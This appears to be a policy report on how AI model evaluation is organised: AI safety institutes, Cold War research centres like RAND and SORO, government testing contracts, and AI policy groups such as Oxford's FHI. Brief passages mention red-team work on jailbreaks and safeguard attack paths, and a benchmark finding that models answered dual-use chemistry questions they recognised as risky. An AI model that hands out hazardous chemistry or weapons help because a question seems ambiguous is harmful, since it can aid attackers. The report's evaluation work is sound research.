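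Smaller institutes can contribute without early access by testing public models in their own languages, joining shared exercises, or writing guidance. Japan AISI, for example, has published a framework for responding to AI incidents. It assumes that incidents are inevitable and focuses on whether an organisation can see what its AI system is doing and contain it. The framework resembles the American guidance of October, and neither required a company to reveal a test result. CEPA warns that if every government writes its own standards, companies will face a confusing patchwork. The international network has tried to limit this by publishing evaluation practices its members agree on.

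### Law, money and publication

The budgets bear little relation to where frontier companies are based. In 2024, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute. The yearly average of C$10 million is within a few million US dollars of the American centre's annual appropriation, although Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are all based in the United States. Britain's much larger spending has paid for staff and probably helped it gain access, because companies benefit more from letting in an evaluator that can find flaws they missed.

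The US centre's publications changed in 2026 because White House officials decided to restrict it, and no law prevented them. Money and legal power don't explain the change. The centre relied on voluntary agreements in 2024 when it published joint results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and UK AISI still publishes about American models on that basis. In June 2026, the US centre had more companies under agreement than ever before.

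A compulsory system could make publication harder. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

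This would give American evaluators the authority over releases that they now lack. It would also give the job to an intelligence agency, which has more reason than NIST to keep its findings secret. Unless Congress required the agency to publish its results, it could delay or allow a model's release without the public learning what the tests found.

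## How Cold War research organisations changed hosts

At the end of the Second World War, the US government wanted to keep the scientists who had developed its radar and atomic bombs, but most wanted to return to their universities. The government eventually paid outside organisations to employ many of the scientists it needed. Several of these organisations later left the company or university that housed them, because of a conflict of interest or student protests. The military usually remained the main customer, and some of the research became harder for outsiders to see.

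### Why the work went outside government

Pay was one reason, because federal rules restricted salaries and hiring, while contractors could largely ignore them, as Gallo (2026) explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report. The pay gap was deliberate, but it caused friction when civil servants and contractors worked on the same project for very different salaries.

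The military also needed advice from people who did not have to please a superior or sell a product. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995) points out that an officer could find it hard to criticise equipment designed on their own commander's orders. A manufacturer might be selling the equipment it was judging. A nonprofit that made no equipment could judge the work of both, and competing manufacturers could trust it with their trade secrets.

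Domestic politics also favoured contractors. In the late 1940s conservative politicians attacked defence spending as "creeping socialism", according to The New Republic's summary of Murphy's book *Pentagon Capitalism*. Paying private organisations was easier to justify than adding thousands of scientists to the federal payroll.

Researchers at the new organisations often wanted time for long-term questions, while their military sponsors wanted results they could use immediately. The founders of RAND, the best known of these organisations, put it in California so that officials in Washington would not interrupt its work with daily requests.

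### What an FFRDC is

Many of these organisations became what the government now calls federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. A federal agency sponsors each centre, and a university, nonprofit or company runs it. Before creating one, the agency must establish that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could do the work as effectively. The first agreement lasts up to five years, and after a review the agency can renew it repeatedly, for up to five years at a time. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

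A long agreement with its sponsor helps a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) keep specialists and learn what the sponsor needs. The centre may also see government and company data that ordinary contractors can't. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest, disclose its activities to its sponsor and not compete with private companies for federal research contracts. It can work for another agency if no private company can do the job. The ban on competing doesn't cover the parent organisation, so a nonprofit that runs an FFRDC can still bid for contracts through its other divisions.

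Congress has also capped what the Defense Department may spend each year at its federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). In ordinary purchasing, an agency sets a minimum quality and takes the lowest bid. With an FFRDC, it looks for the best work it can get, so the limit has to be on total spending.

In February 2026, 12 agencies sponsored 41 federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), some of which now test AI systems. The centres spent $31.8 billion on research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, a federal statistical release from NCSES. The federal government provided $31.3 billion of that, or about 98%. An FFRDC can therefore be independent of industry while relying almost completely on the government for funding.

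The government adopted the name "federally funded research and development centre" (FFRDC) in 1967 but had no common policy for the centres until 1984. Before then, each agency decided for itself who owned a centre's assets after it closed and who controlled whether its studies could circulate outside the agency. Publication rights at FFRDCs were unsettled for decades, and those of AI evaluators have been similarly unsettled.

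### RAND leaves Douglas Aircraft, 1948

The Army Air Forces started Project RAND just after the Second World War under a contract with the manufacturer Douglas Aircraft. RAND's researchers advised the air force on future weapons, some of which Douglas might hope to build. Rival manufacturers suspected that Douglas would hear about the air force's plans early or influence the advice. Douglas worried that officers would turn down its bids to avoid appearing to favour it.

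On 14 May 1948 the project separated from Douglas and became an independent nonprofit, according to RAND. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together provided $1 million in operating capital, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable. The air force moved its research contract to the new organisation that November and remained its main customer.

The separation ended the conflict of interest with Douglas but left RAND dependent on the air force. In 1952 the Ford Foundation enlarged its loan so RAND could take on a wider range of research. RAND later also ran FFRDCs for the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, both dating from 1984. It now works on AI policy too.

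In the 1950s, long-range studies by centres like RAND sometimes contradicted military policy. But the historian Joy Rohde writes in an essay for the Stimson Center that RAND's research helped inform the expansion of American bombing during the Vietnam War. According to a history of RAND's wartime work that she cites, its most influential studies mostly encouraged policymakers to continue what they were already inclined to do. Cause and effect are hard to trace, according to the same history, since officials may have paid more attention to studies they liked.

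### Project Camelot and American University, 1965 to 1969

The Army founded the Special Operations Research Office (SORO) in 1956 to study psychological warfare, revolutions and guerrilla movements, and paid American University in Washington to run it. The university had twice lost its accreditation by the early 1950s, but with SORO it became one of the ten universities most involved in federal social research.

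Project Camelot was supposed to be SORO's biggest study. The Defense Department planned to spend $4 million to $6 million over three or four years on a model that would predict when a society was heading for internal war and identify what might prevent it. SORO's staff would list possible causes, compare them with 21 conflicts since 1940, and then study five countries that seemed at risk. A final study of one country would test the model's predictions.

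*Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007) describes how Camelot collapsed before the research began. In the spring of 1965 the anthropologist Hugo Nutini, who was exploring possible research in Chile for SORO, told Chilean academics that the National Science Foundation was paying for the project. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist working in Chile who had turned down an invitation to join, used his copy of the project's task statement to show them that the Army was the sponsor.

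Politicians and newspapers in Chile were furious, and so was the American ambassador, who had known nothing about Nutini's visit. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled Camelot on 8 July 1965, hours before a congressional inquiry was due to begin. Rohde argues that the main cause was a struggle between the State Department and the Pentagon. The State Department resented the Pentagon's growing role in foreign policy and used the scandal to demand a say over military research abroad.

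The next day, the Army told SORO to break the same subject into small studies that would not look like parts of a single programme. The Pentagon then classified more documents and told researchers not to publish the connection between a study and its larger purpose. The Army also barred staff from discussing their work programme in public, and some of SORO's most senior researchers resigned.

A new State Department council began reviewing government research that might cause trouble abroad. It refused only six of the 284 projects it considered in its first two years, but in the first year it imposed conditions on 40% of projects, often requiring greater secrecy. The council's job was to prevent diplomatic embarrassment, and classifying a study was an easy way to do that. Its reviews therefore made some research less visible to the public without checking its quality.

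SORO changed its name to the Center for Research in Social Systems in 1966, but students continued to protest against it. American University ended its relationship with the centre in 1969. Nearly all of the staff then moved to the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit contractor, according to Dayé's book review *Joy Rohde. Armed with Expertise*. The new host published studies of revolutionary warfare and of the military's civilian aid projects in the early 1970s.

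### Stanford and MIT give up their laboratories, 1970 and 1973

Stanford's trustees founded the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to do contract research and help businesses in the western United States. By the late 1960s the Defense Department was one of its largest customers. In April 1969 students occupied a campus electronics laboratory for nine days to protest military research at Stanford and SRI. Many wanted the university to tighten its control of the institute and end its war work.

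Stanford's trustees gave up the institute instead. SRI became an independent nonprofit in 1970 and renamed itself SRI International in 1977. It kept working for the military. Stanford no longer had to answer for that work, but it had also given up the authority the protesters wanted it to use.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a similar problem with its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. After protests in 1969, MIT tried to shift the laboratory towards civilian work but could not find enough civilian funding to replace the military contracts. In 1970 it renamed the laboratory after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, and announced that the laboratory would separate from MIT. Draper Laboratory became an independent nonprofit on 1 July 1973. The Navy remained a major customer,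 and Draper later designed guidance systems for its Trident missiles.

MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, a military research laboratory that dates from 1951. (Gallo dates it to the war, but the wartime organisation was its predecessor, MIT's Radiation Laboratory.) By 1994 Lincoln had about 2,300 staff and $328 million in funding, including $275 million from the Defense Department. It was probably easier for MIT to defend than a laboratory that designed missile guidance, because it stood on government land away from the main campus and concentrated on research and prototypes.

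Other universities also withdrew from defence research, but the research continued. A group of them had lent their names to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon. AIP's *University Ties with Institute for Defense Analyses Ended* reported at the time that they ended those ties in 1968 after critics accused them of being too involved in defence work. The institute carried on and had about 800 staff in the mid-1990s.

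### Did protest end the research or hide it?

Rohde's book, *Armed with Expertise* (2013), argues that protest moved military social research from universities to contractors without ending it. University researchers had colleagues who could question their methods, and students and journalists could find out what they were doing. Contractors working on classified studies faced much less of this scrutiny. Johnson's review, *Armed with Expertise* (2015), summarises Rohde's view that without open discussion and peer review, the contractors' scholarship often turned into groupthink.

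The evidence from SORO strongly supports the first part of the argument, because nearly all the staff found a new employer and similar studies continued. But Rohde's own figures qualify the claim that protest did not end the research. The Pentagon had $27 million for research on foreign areas in the 1968 fiscal year. After Congress cut the money, the Pentagon's budget for social research related to foreign affairs was $3.3 million in 1969 and close to zero in later years. The two figures may not cover the same work, and some studies may have continued under other budget headings. Still, a fall of nearly 90% is too large to explain only by research moving elsewhere, and although some of the work continued less visibly, much of it probably stopped.

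Congress tried to limit military influence over universities more generally. The Mansfield Amendment allowed the Defense Department to fund only research with a "direct and apparent" relationship to military needs, which made it harder for academics to use defence money for basic research. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, published in Science for the People, a magazine founded by critics of military science, says that military work left the universities for a time or became more obviously military.

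Historians disagree about how Camelot affected academics. Mark Solovey argues that the scandal led scholars to doubt that social science could be separated from politics. Ron Robin also treats it as the point when confidence in a neutral, scientific study of society collapsed. Rohde found little sign of this in the months after the cancellation. At a joint meeting of professional associations in December 1965, the panel was so sympathetic to Camelot that SORO's staff felt no need to defend themselves. Many academics were angrier about the State Department's reviews, which they saw as censorship, than about the Army's funding.

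Dayé accepts that social research split into civilian and military parts but objects to Rohde calling this "militarization", which suggests that the military took over places where academics already worked. The military had created many of the research centres itself, so they served its purposes from the start. On this view, American University had less independence to protect at SORO than the protests implied, and it lost less when SORO left. Dayé also points out that civilian researchers shared Camelot's aim of predicting and influencing social change, so this aim alone doesn't prove military influence.

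Johnson's main criticism is that Rohde studied one organisation closely without comparing it with similar ones. A comparison with SRI and Draper would probably be useful. A customer can test a missile guidance system even if no academic reviews the design. A theory about the causes of revolution is much harder to test, so losing critical colleagues probably did more damage at SORO than at Draper.

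### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

An organisation can move only if somebody elsewhere will pay for its work. The Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote the 1995 history of the defence centres, worked for Congress and had no other major client. Congress created it in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, which was meant to stop either party from controlling its conclusions.

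Of Congress's other research bodies, the General Accounting Office mainly evaluated existing government programmes and the Congressional Research Service answered questions quickly, according to The Black Vault's *OTA Reports, 1993*, an introduction to an archive of the Office of Technology Assessment's publications. That office spent longer on each subject, and some members of Congress complained that its reports arrived too late to help them vote.

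Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own costs. The office was easy to cut because it cost a little over $20 million a year and few voters defended it. Some Republicans also resented its sceptical reports in the 1980s on President Reagan's plans for missile defence, although the general budget cuts are enough to explain the closure. Congress withdrew the funding, and the office closed on 29 September 1995, about three months after publishing its history of the defence centres.

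The balanced board protected the office from capture by one party, but not from a majority in Congress that no longer wanted to fund it. Congress didn't have to repeal the law that created the office, and that law is still on the books. The bill to give the US government's AI testing centre a basis in law would likewise leave Congress free to stop funding the centre.

### Why organisations move, and what they lose

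Five causes recur in these cases. Some created the outside organisations, and others forced them to find a new host or close.

| Cause | Case | What the change solved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | RAND and Douglas Aircraft | A manufacturer no longer housed the air force's advisers | Dependence on the air force |
| Secrecy | Defence centres at universities | Universities could keep to open research | Classified work, with fewer academics nearby |
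| Protest | SORO, SRI and Draper | The university no longer had to answer for the work | Military customers |
| Pay | Wartime scientists hired through contractors | The government could use people it could not recruit directly | Resentment over unequal salaries |
| Loss of a sponsor | Former defence FFRDCs; the Office of Technology Assessment | The sponsor no longer had to support the organisation | Former FFRDCs could seek other customers; the office closed |

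Secrecy and student protest often both contributed to research centres leaving universities. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a gradual shift from university centres to independent nonprofits, partly because universities thought classified work conflicted with open inquiry. Secrecy also strengthened students' case for removing a centre, because their own professors could not read its research.

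The Defense Department has had more than 70 FFRDCs over the years. The number at any one time peaked at 43 and fell to fewer than ten by the mid-1970s. Most of the centres that lost the designation survived in another form, sometimes as ordinary companies. Their skills were still useful to the government, and they no longer faced the designation's limits on competing for work.

The most common drawback of a move was weaker scrutiny of the research organisation's relationship with its funder, which otherwise continued. Stanford could have refused a military contract on SRI's behalf and still had students to teach and donors to support it, whereas an independent contractor that refused its main customer might have to dismiss its staff. Moving from a university to a contractor therefore made the researchers more dependent on the same funder.

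An organisation that moves can also lose experienced people and need money it doesn't have. SORO lost senior researchers before it left American University, and RAND needed the Ford Foundation's help to survive outside Douglas. METR similarly needed donors when it separated from the Alignment Research Center in 2023.

A university that objects to secret AI evaluations on its campus would face much the same choice as Stanford did in 1969. It could expel the evaluators, who could probably continue under a contractor that cares less about publication, or it could keep them and insist on the right to publish, at the risk of losing the contract.

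## Evaluation under government contract

Government testing institutes rarely employ all the chemists, virologists and software engineers their tests require, so they contract out some of the work. A contractor might write test questions, grade a model's answers, or employ people whom a ministry can't easily hire. In 2025 UK AISI needed specialists to write the International AI Safety Report. Its parent ministry, DSIT, published a notice titled *International Resource* (2025) seeking an outside organisation to find, employ and pay them.

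### From tender to delivery

A purchase often begins with a tender, which is a public invitation to bid. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) was a tender for tests of what models can do in areas of chemistry and biology that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Bidders had a month to reply, and DSIT could decide to hire nobody.

The consulting firm Deloitte beat two other bidders for the contract and signed it in February 2025, according to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025). The statement of work required Deloitte to write questions or tasks, draw up marking schemes, measure how well human experts did, and have experts grade the answers. UK AISI promised detailed guidance on each deliverable. Deloitte planned to subcontract the laboratory studies, which made up 9% of the work. The tender had offered a 12-month contract, with a six-month extension if both sides agreed.

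The contract sets the price and often names the people who will do the work. The AI Safety Institute's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) is an order form for a survey by Faculty. It has separate schedules for the specification, prices and key staff, and it excludes Faculty's own terms. If payment depends on deliverables, a buyer can refuse to pay for bad survey questions, but only if its staff know enough to recognise them.

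The government and the contractor must also agree on who will own the finished test and who may see it. In the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* tender, for example, newly developed evaluation tools are private to the Commission. Keeping a test secret stops companies from training their models on its questions, but other researchers then can't check the questions for mistakes.

Awarding contracts by competition takes months, and frontier companies can release several models in that time. Deloitte's contract came six months after the tender. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, took more than four months to go from its first notice, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), to signed agreements. The European tender, valued at €9 million in MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025),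 opened in May 2025, and work on at least one part began the following January.

A direct award, in which the government picks a supplier without inviting bids, is much faster, but other suppliers get no chance to offer better or cheaper work. DSIT (2024) gives 1 January 2024 as the date of one award to Faculty, and the contract started ten days later. An earlier contract notice on the government's procurement site, Find a Tender, cited a "unique capability" at Faculty. DSIT's *Automated benchmarking and red line knowledge identification (Chem)* (2024) said that, for technical reasons, only Signature Science, a Texas firm, could do the work.

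These explanations were plausible when the field was new and few firms had tested a language model for chemical risks. By mid-2025 there were more suppliers to choose from. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized organisations. The ministry gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%, and chose Rethink Priorities UK, a research nonprofit.

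The table lists the main purchases with published values, including an earlier Deloitte contract from DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024).

| Buyer | Contractor | Work | Value | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Faculty | Safety research, 2023 | £487,325 | Justified by a "unique capability" |
| UK AISI | Faculty | Research including jailbreaks and targeted phishing, 2024 | £1,054,475 | Direct award |
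| UK AISI | Signature Science | Chemistry benchmark, 2024 | £148,897 | One bid, no public call |
| UK AISI | Deloitte | Biology benchmark, 2024 | £400,000 | Four bids |
| UK AISI | Faculty | Survey of model safeguards, 2024–25 | £298,630 | Order through a government purchasing system for AI |
| UK AISI | Deloitte | Chemistry benchmark and support for biology trials, 2025 | £950,000 | Three bids |
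| UK AISI | Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on cyber and autonomous capabilities, 2025 | £5 million; first estimate £2.5 million | 18 bids |
| US centre | Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science | Chemical and biological tests, ordered as needed from 2025 | Ceiling of $3 million | Open competition |
| EU AI Office | Several consortia | Technical help with risk assessment, 2026–28 | €9 million | Public tender in six lots |

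In the US, NIST approved five suppliers for one year, with options to renew for up to four more years. The centre can order a test when it needs one without running a full competition each time, and it does not have to spend the full $3 million.

### Grants and unpaid agreements

UK AISI also gives grants, which leave researchers more room than contracts do to choose the question. Its Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI safety (DSIT, 2025). The institute has also combined the two methods by awarding a £2.3 million contract to run a fund that collected evaluations from outsiders to expand the institute's own suite (Contracts Finder, 2025).

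The US centre's work with the data company Scale AI is closer to an unpaid exchange. The two signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) in February 2025. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and expertise but cannot legally pay its partner. Scale still has a commercial reason to take part. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cared about.

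The first product was DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that Scale published in October 2026. The government chose the subject. Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could help with either a useful material or a dangerous one. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them.

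Scale ran the benchmark on about 30 frontier models. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they identified it as potentially dual-use. The researchers expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. These results may be more useful to a government than the accuracy scores, because they suggest that models can identify a danger and still answer. However, DualChem's questions are ambiguous by design, so answering one isn't necessarily a failure.

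A government can also demand evaluation rights when it buys AI for its own use. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing. The clause would let the government test systems for safety, bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". The government's leverage comes from the sale, so it would be weakest with a company that doesn't need government customers. The clause would also let whichever administration is in office decide what counts as a fault. The GSA arranged for the US centre to help agencies with testing, which kept some of the expertise inside government.

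### Four ways to develop a test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that helps a government decide which tests to buy and which to build itself. The framework covers developing a test, which is partly separate from running it or interpreting the results.

The paper compares four ways to develop a test. A government institute can do it alone, which offers independence and access to secrets but is expensive and does little to help outside evaluators grow. It can work jointly with contractors, which adds specialist skills but requires more coordination. It can fund outsiders to work independently, which encourages experiments and lets several groups try to replicate a result but gives the government less control over quality. Or the AI company can develop the test itself, which is cheap and draws on deep expertise but creates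 the clearest conflict of interest.

The abstract promises nine criteria for choosing among these, though the text sets out eight. Four concern the risk:

- the specialist knowledge needed to understand it;
- how sensitive the information is, and whether developers need security clearances;
- how urgently the government needs the test;
- whether the developer has a strong incentive to prevent the harm.

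The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it requires;
- what it costs to develop;
- the technical skill it requires;
- how easily others can verify that the test works.

To apply the criteria, a government first asks who has the skills, clearances, access and money to develop the test. Among those who do, it then asks who would be quickest, who is independent enough given the severity of the risk, and whether the government could detect a bad test if the developer's interests differed from the public's. The worked examples also include two other factors, how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the methods are.

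One example is a test of whether a model can explain published chemistry that would help someone make a weapon. Developing the test requires chemists who understand weapons, but little or no classified information and only ordinary access to a model, so a consultancy, a nonprofit, a government institute or an AI company could do it. The AI company looks worse in the framework's second step because it benefits if the test is easy. A consultancy with no AI clients would be more independent, and the government could have other chemists check its questions. The framework would therefore favour buying or funding this test, much as UK AISI did with Deloitte.

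Tests of whether a model can solve the particular problems that stopped past weapons programmes are harder to contract out. The details of those problems may be secret, and few outsiders would be allowed to see them. Evaluators may also need a version of the model without safeguards so that they can try many ways of getting the information out of it. For a similar test on advanced biological weapons, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that government bodies do the work in-house.

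The framework has no rule for weighing the criteria against one another, so two officials could use it and reach different answers. It also makes public bodies the natural choice when independence matters most. That is reasonable when the concern is commercial conflicts of interest, but a government can have political reasons to suppress a result, as the White House's restrictions on the US centre showed. Some contributors to the framework worked for organisations that stood to gain from more outside funding, including SecureBio and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which both later joined a winning bid in Europe.

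### Europe's six lots

The EU's AI Office has the legal power to evaluate models, but in a 2025 tender it sought outsiders to supply much of the expertise. Five of the tender's six lots each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. The sixth covers software for testing AI agents. Contractors on the five risk lots hold workshops on how harm could happen, propose thresholds, build tests and brief the AI Office on new developments.

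The consortium for the weapons lot includes several organisations that already evaluate frontier AI. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names the nonprofit FAR.AI as leader, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The consortium will also assess frontier models. The lot had a budget of €1.8 million for three years, an average of about €100,000 a year for each of the six organisations. The budget could pay for some good tests but probably not for several large trials with human participants. SecureBio will save some effort by adapting tests it has already built, including its Virology Capabilities Test (SecureBio, 2026).

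The Commission chose a consultancy, Technopolis Group, for the work on social harms. *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) lists the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford among the firm's partners. Technopolis had also helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose AI. That experience should help it design relevant tests, but it may also make the firm slow to notice weaknesses in the code.

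The AI Office remains responsible for enforcement, but it can't judge the results well without understanding how its contractors built the tests. A low score might mean that a model is safe or that the contractor used weak prompts. The tender partly addresses this by involving the office in the risk workshops and requiring a standard reporting template.

### National laboratories and MITRE

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for housing evaluation at an institution whose staff already have security clearances. The US Energy Department's national laboratories, most of which are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), employ people who know which answers would help a weapons designer. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's weapons agency, to test Claude for nuclear risks. OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory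 agreed the same year to study how models help people with biological laboratory work.

In both cases a company went to a government-backed host for expertise it lacked, and the host needed the company's models. The government's experts could also decide what was too sensitive to share, even with the company.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), opened a laboratory in 2024 to test AI systems for government use. An agency that sponsors one of these centres can assign work without a new competition, because it has already chosen the operator. This saves time when a problem is urgent. But a long relationship makes it harder for the agency to change supplier if the testing is poor.

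Some sensitive subjects don't need this kind of host. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much of the work on biological risk requires no clearance, since a test can measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory methods. Classifying all of it would exclude many capable people and make the results harder to check.

### Contractors on both sides

The specialists who can test frontier models often work for governments and AI companies at the same time. SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models by invitation, is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, and builds tests for the US centre and the EU AI Office. Frontier Design tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and also holds one of the five US agreements. Signature Science offers in *National Security* to assess model safeguards for "AI stakeholders", and also works for the British and American governments.

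Hiring evaluators that also work for AI companies has advantages for a government. An evaluator learns from each model it tests, and a government that refused to hire anyone with industry clients would have few good bidders left. But a contractor may go easier on a company that is also its client, or may carry knowledge of secret government tests into its commercial work. SecureBio's rules on payment and publication reduce the first risk but do less about the second, which calls for separate teams and strict control of the test questions.

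Deloitte gained much of its expertise in biological risk in 2024, when it bought the business of Gryphon Scientific, a small biosecurity consultancy that had helped Anthropic test Claude the year before. The deal gave Deloitte a team that few rivals could match. It also moved those specialists into a large contractor that sells many other services, including advice to businesses on using AI.

Scale AI has a more direct conflict of interest. In June 2025, four months after Scale's agreement with the US centre, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. A Scale benchmark might rank Meta's models against those of its competitors, and seeing the questions early could help Meta prepare.

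There is no public evidence that Meta saw DualChem's questions or influenced the benchmark. The government's choice of subject and the use of expert reviewers also limited what Scale could decide alone. Still, Fenkell said keeping the data away from models was essential to trusting the results, and this separation is harder to verify when Meta, an AI developer, owns almost half of Scale, which built the test. The US centre could reduce the risk by keeping some questions itself and testing the models separately.

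A conflict of interest can arise after a contract ends, as Faculty's case shows. Under its last listed contract, Faculty was to map how attackers might reach selected closed-source AI systems and what safeguards stood in the way. DSIT (2024) expected Faculty to become a "significant strategic collaborator" of the institute's safeguards team. The contract ended in March 2025, before Accenture bought Faculty and Anthropic hired it as an evaluator, but Faculty may have taken useful knowledge of the British government's concerns into its new role.

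A check for conflicts at signing would have missed both Meta's investment and Accenture's purchase. A contract can cover such changes by requiring the supplier to report new owners and major AI clients, and by letting the government end the work or take back sensitive material. Faculty's 2024 order form listed no special terms, so any such protection had to come from the government's standard conditions.

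### Keeping the knowledge inside

When a contract ends, the contractor's staff take much of what they learned with them. The institute may keep the questions and code but lose the people who know why one prompt worked and another failed. Losing them makes it harder to update a test for the next model and easier for the existing supplier to win the next contract. In June 2026, DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue its support for UK AISI because the programme needed "immediate continuity of delivery" (DSIT, 2026).

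Joint development reduces the loss, provided the institute has enough specialists to take part. UK AISI gave Deloitte detailed guidance, which suggests that the institute kept control of the design.

Evaluation is harder to keep open to the public when it is done under government contract. Procurement notices usually give the supplier and the price, but the full specification may be available only to bidders, and the public may never see the results. Notices can also come late. The notice for UK AISI's £2.3 million evaluation fund is dated October 2025, more than six months after the contract ended.

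## AI policy research in universities, think tanks and companies

AI policy researchers rarely test models themselves. They study which dangers evaluators should look for, what a worrying result means, and what governments or companies should do about it. Evaluators need this work because a test score does not show how much harm to expect.

Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimated how much AI could increase the risk of bioterrorism, in a study summarised in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In his scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five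 specialist forecasters gave similar median estimates, but all were very uncertain.

AI policy researchers work in universities, think tanks and AI companies. Several of the best-known groups have changed hosts or closed since 2021, usually after a dispute over hiring, money or what they could publish.

### What each host offers

University researchers work under a name that officials and journalists already trust, and they have students to teach and recruit. Tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only for serious reasons, lets a professor publish unpopular findings without fear of dismissal. But most policy researchers at universities don't have tenure and work on contracts that last as long as a grant.

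In return, researchers have to accept the university's pay scales, hiring panels and contract office. Universities also charge overhead, a share of each grant that pays for buildings and administration. If overhead is 50% of direct costs, a $1.5 million grant pays for $1 million of research. Few university groups can afford the computing power to experiment on the largest models, though much policy research doesn't need it.

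A think tank can hire someone without a doctorate, sign a contract quickly and publish a report while a bill is still before a legislature. It has no tuition income and usually no endowment, so it may have to lay off staff when a donor stops giving. An AI company pays better than a think tank or a university and can show its researchers unreleased models and internal data. However, it decides what they may publish, and it has a commercial interest in the policies they study.

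### The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with enough money from the entrepreneur James Martin to pay a few people for three years. The institute studied large, neglected questions about humanity's future and became one of the first academic groups to take the risks of advanced AI seriously.

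Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that staff at first sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills, such as human enhancement for a European Union project and, for the reinsurance company Amlin, the risks of shared computer models. The institute's main funders gave it about £4.2 million in total between 2005 and 2016.

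Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* then attracted much larger donations. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant came from the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, which housed FHI. The institute grew to about 40 staff, began funding doctoral students across the university and set up a two-year programme for young researchers. At least eight of its members spoke to the British parliament.

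The institute could not spend much of the 2018 grant because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and later stopped most hiring. Sandberg writes that hiring senior people from other disciplines was nearly impossible. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, staff had to read and write 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. They jokingly called that amount of work "the Oxford" and used it as a unit.

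These delays also stopped some research. In 2020 Jan Kulveit led a project at FHI that forecast the spread of Covid-19. A donor offered money to extend it to the whole world, but the extension never happened. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the university could not easily accept the grant, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

Oxford also had complaints about FHI. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. They once failed to cancel a guest's SIM card, so the philosophy faculty kept paying the monthly charge. These were small matters, but a former member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the institute constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. By then FHI had outgrown the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty valued articles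 in prestigious philosophy journals, while the institute cared more about ideas that might influence governments or companies.

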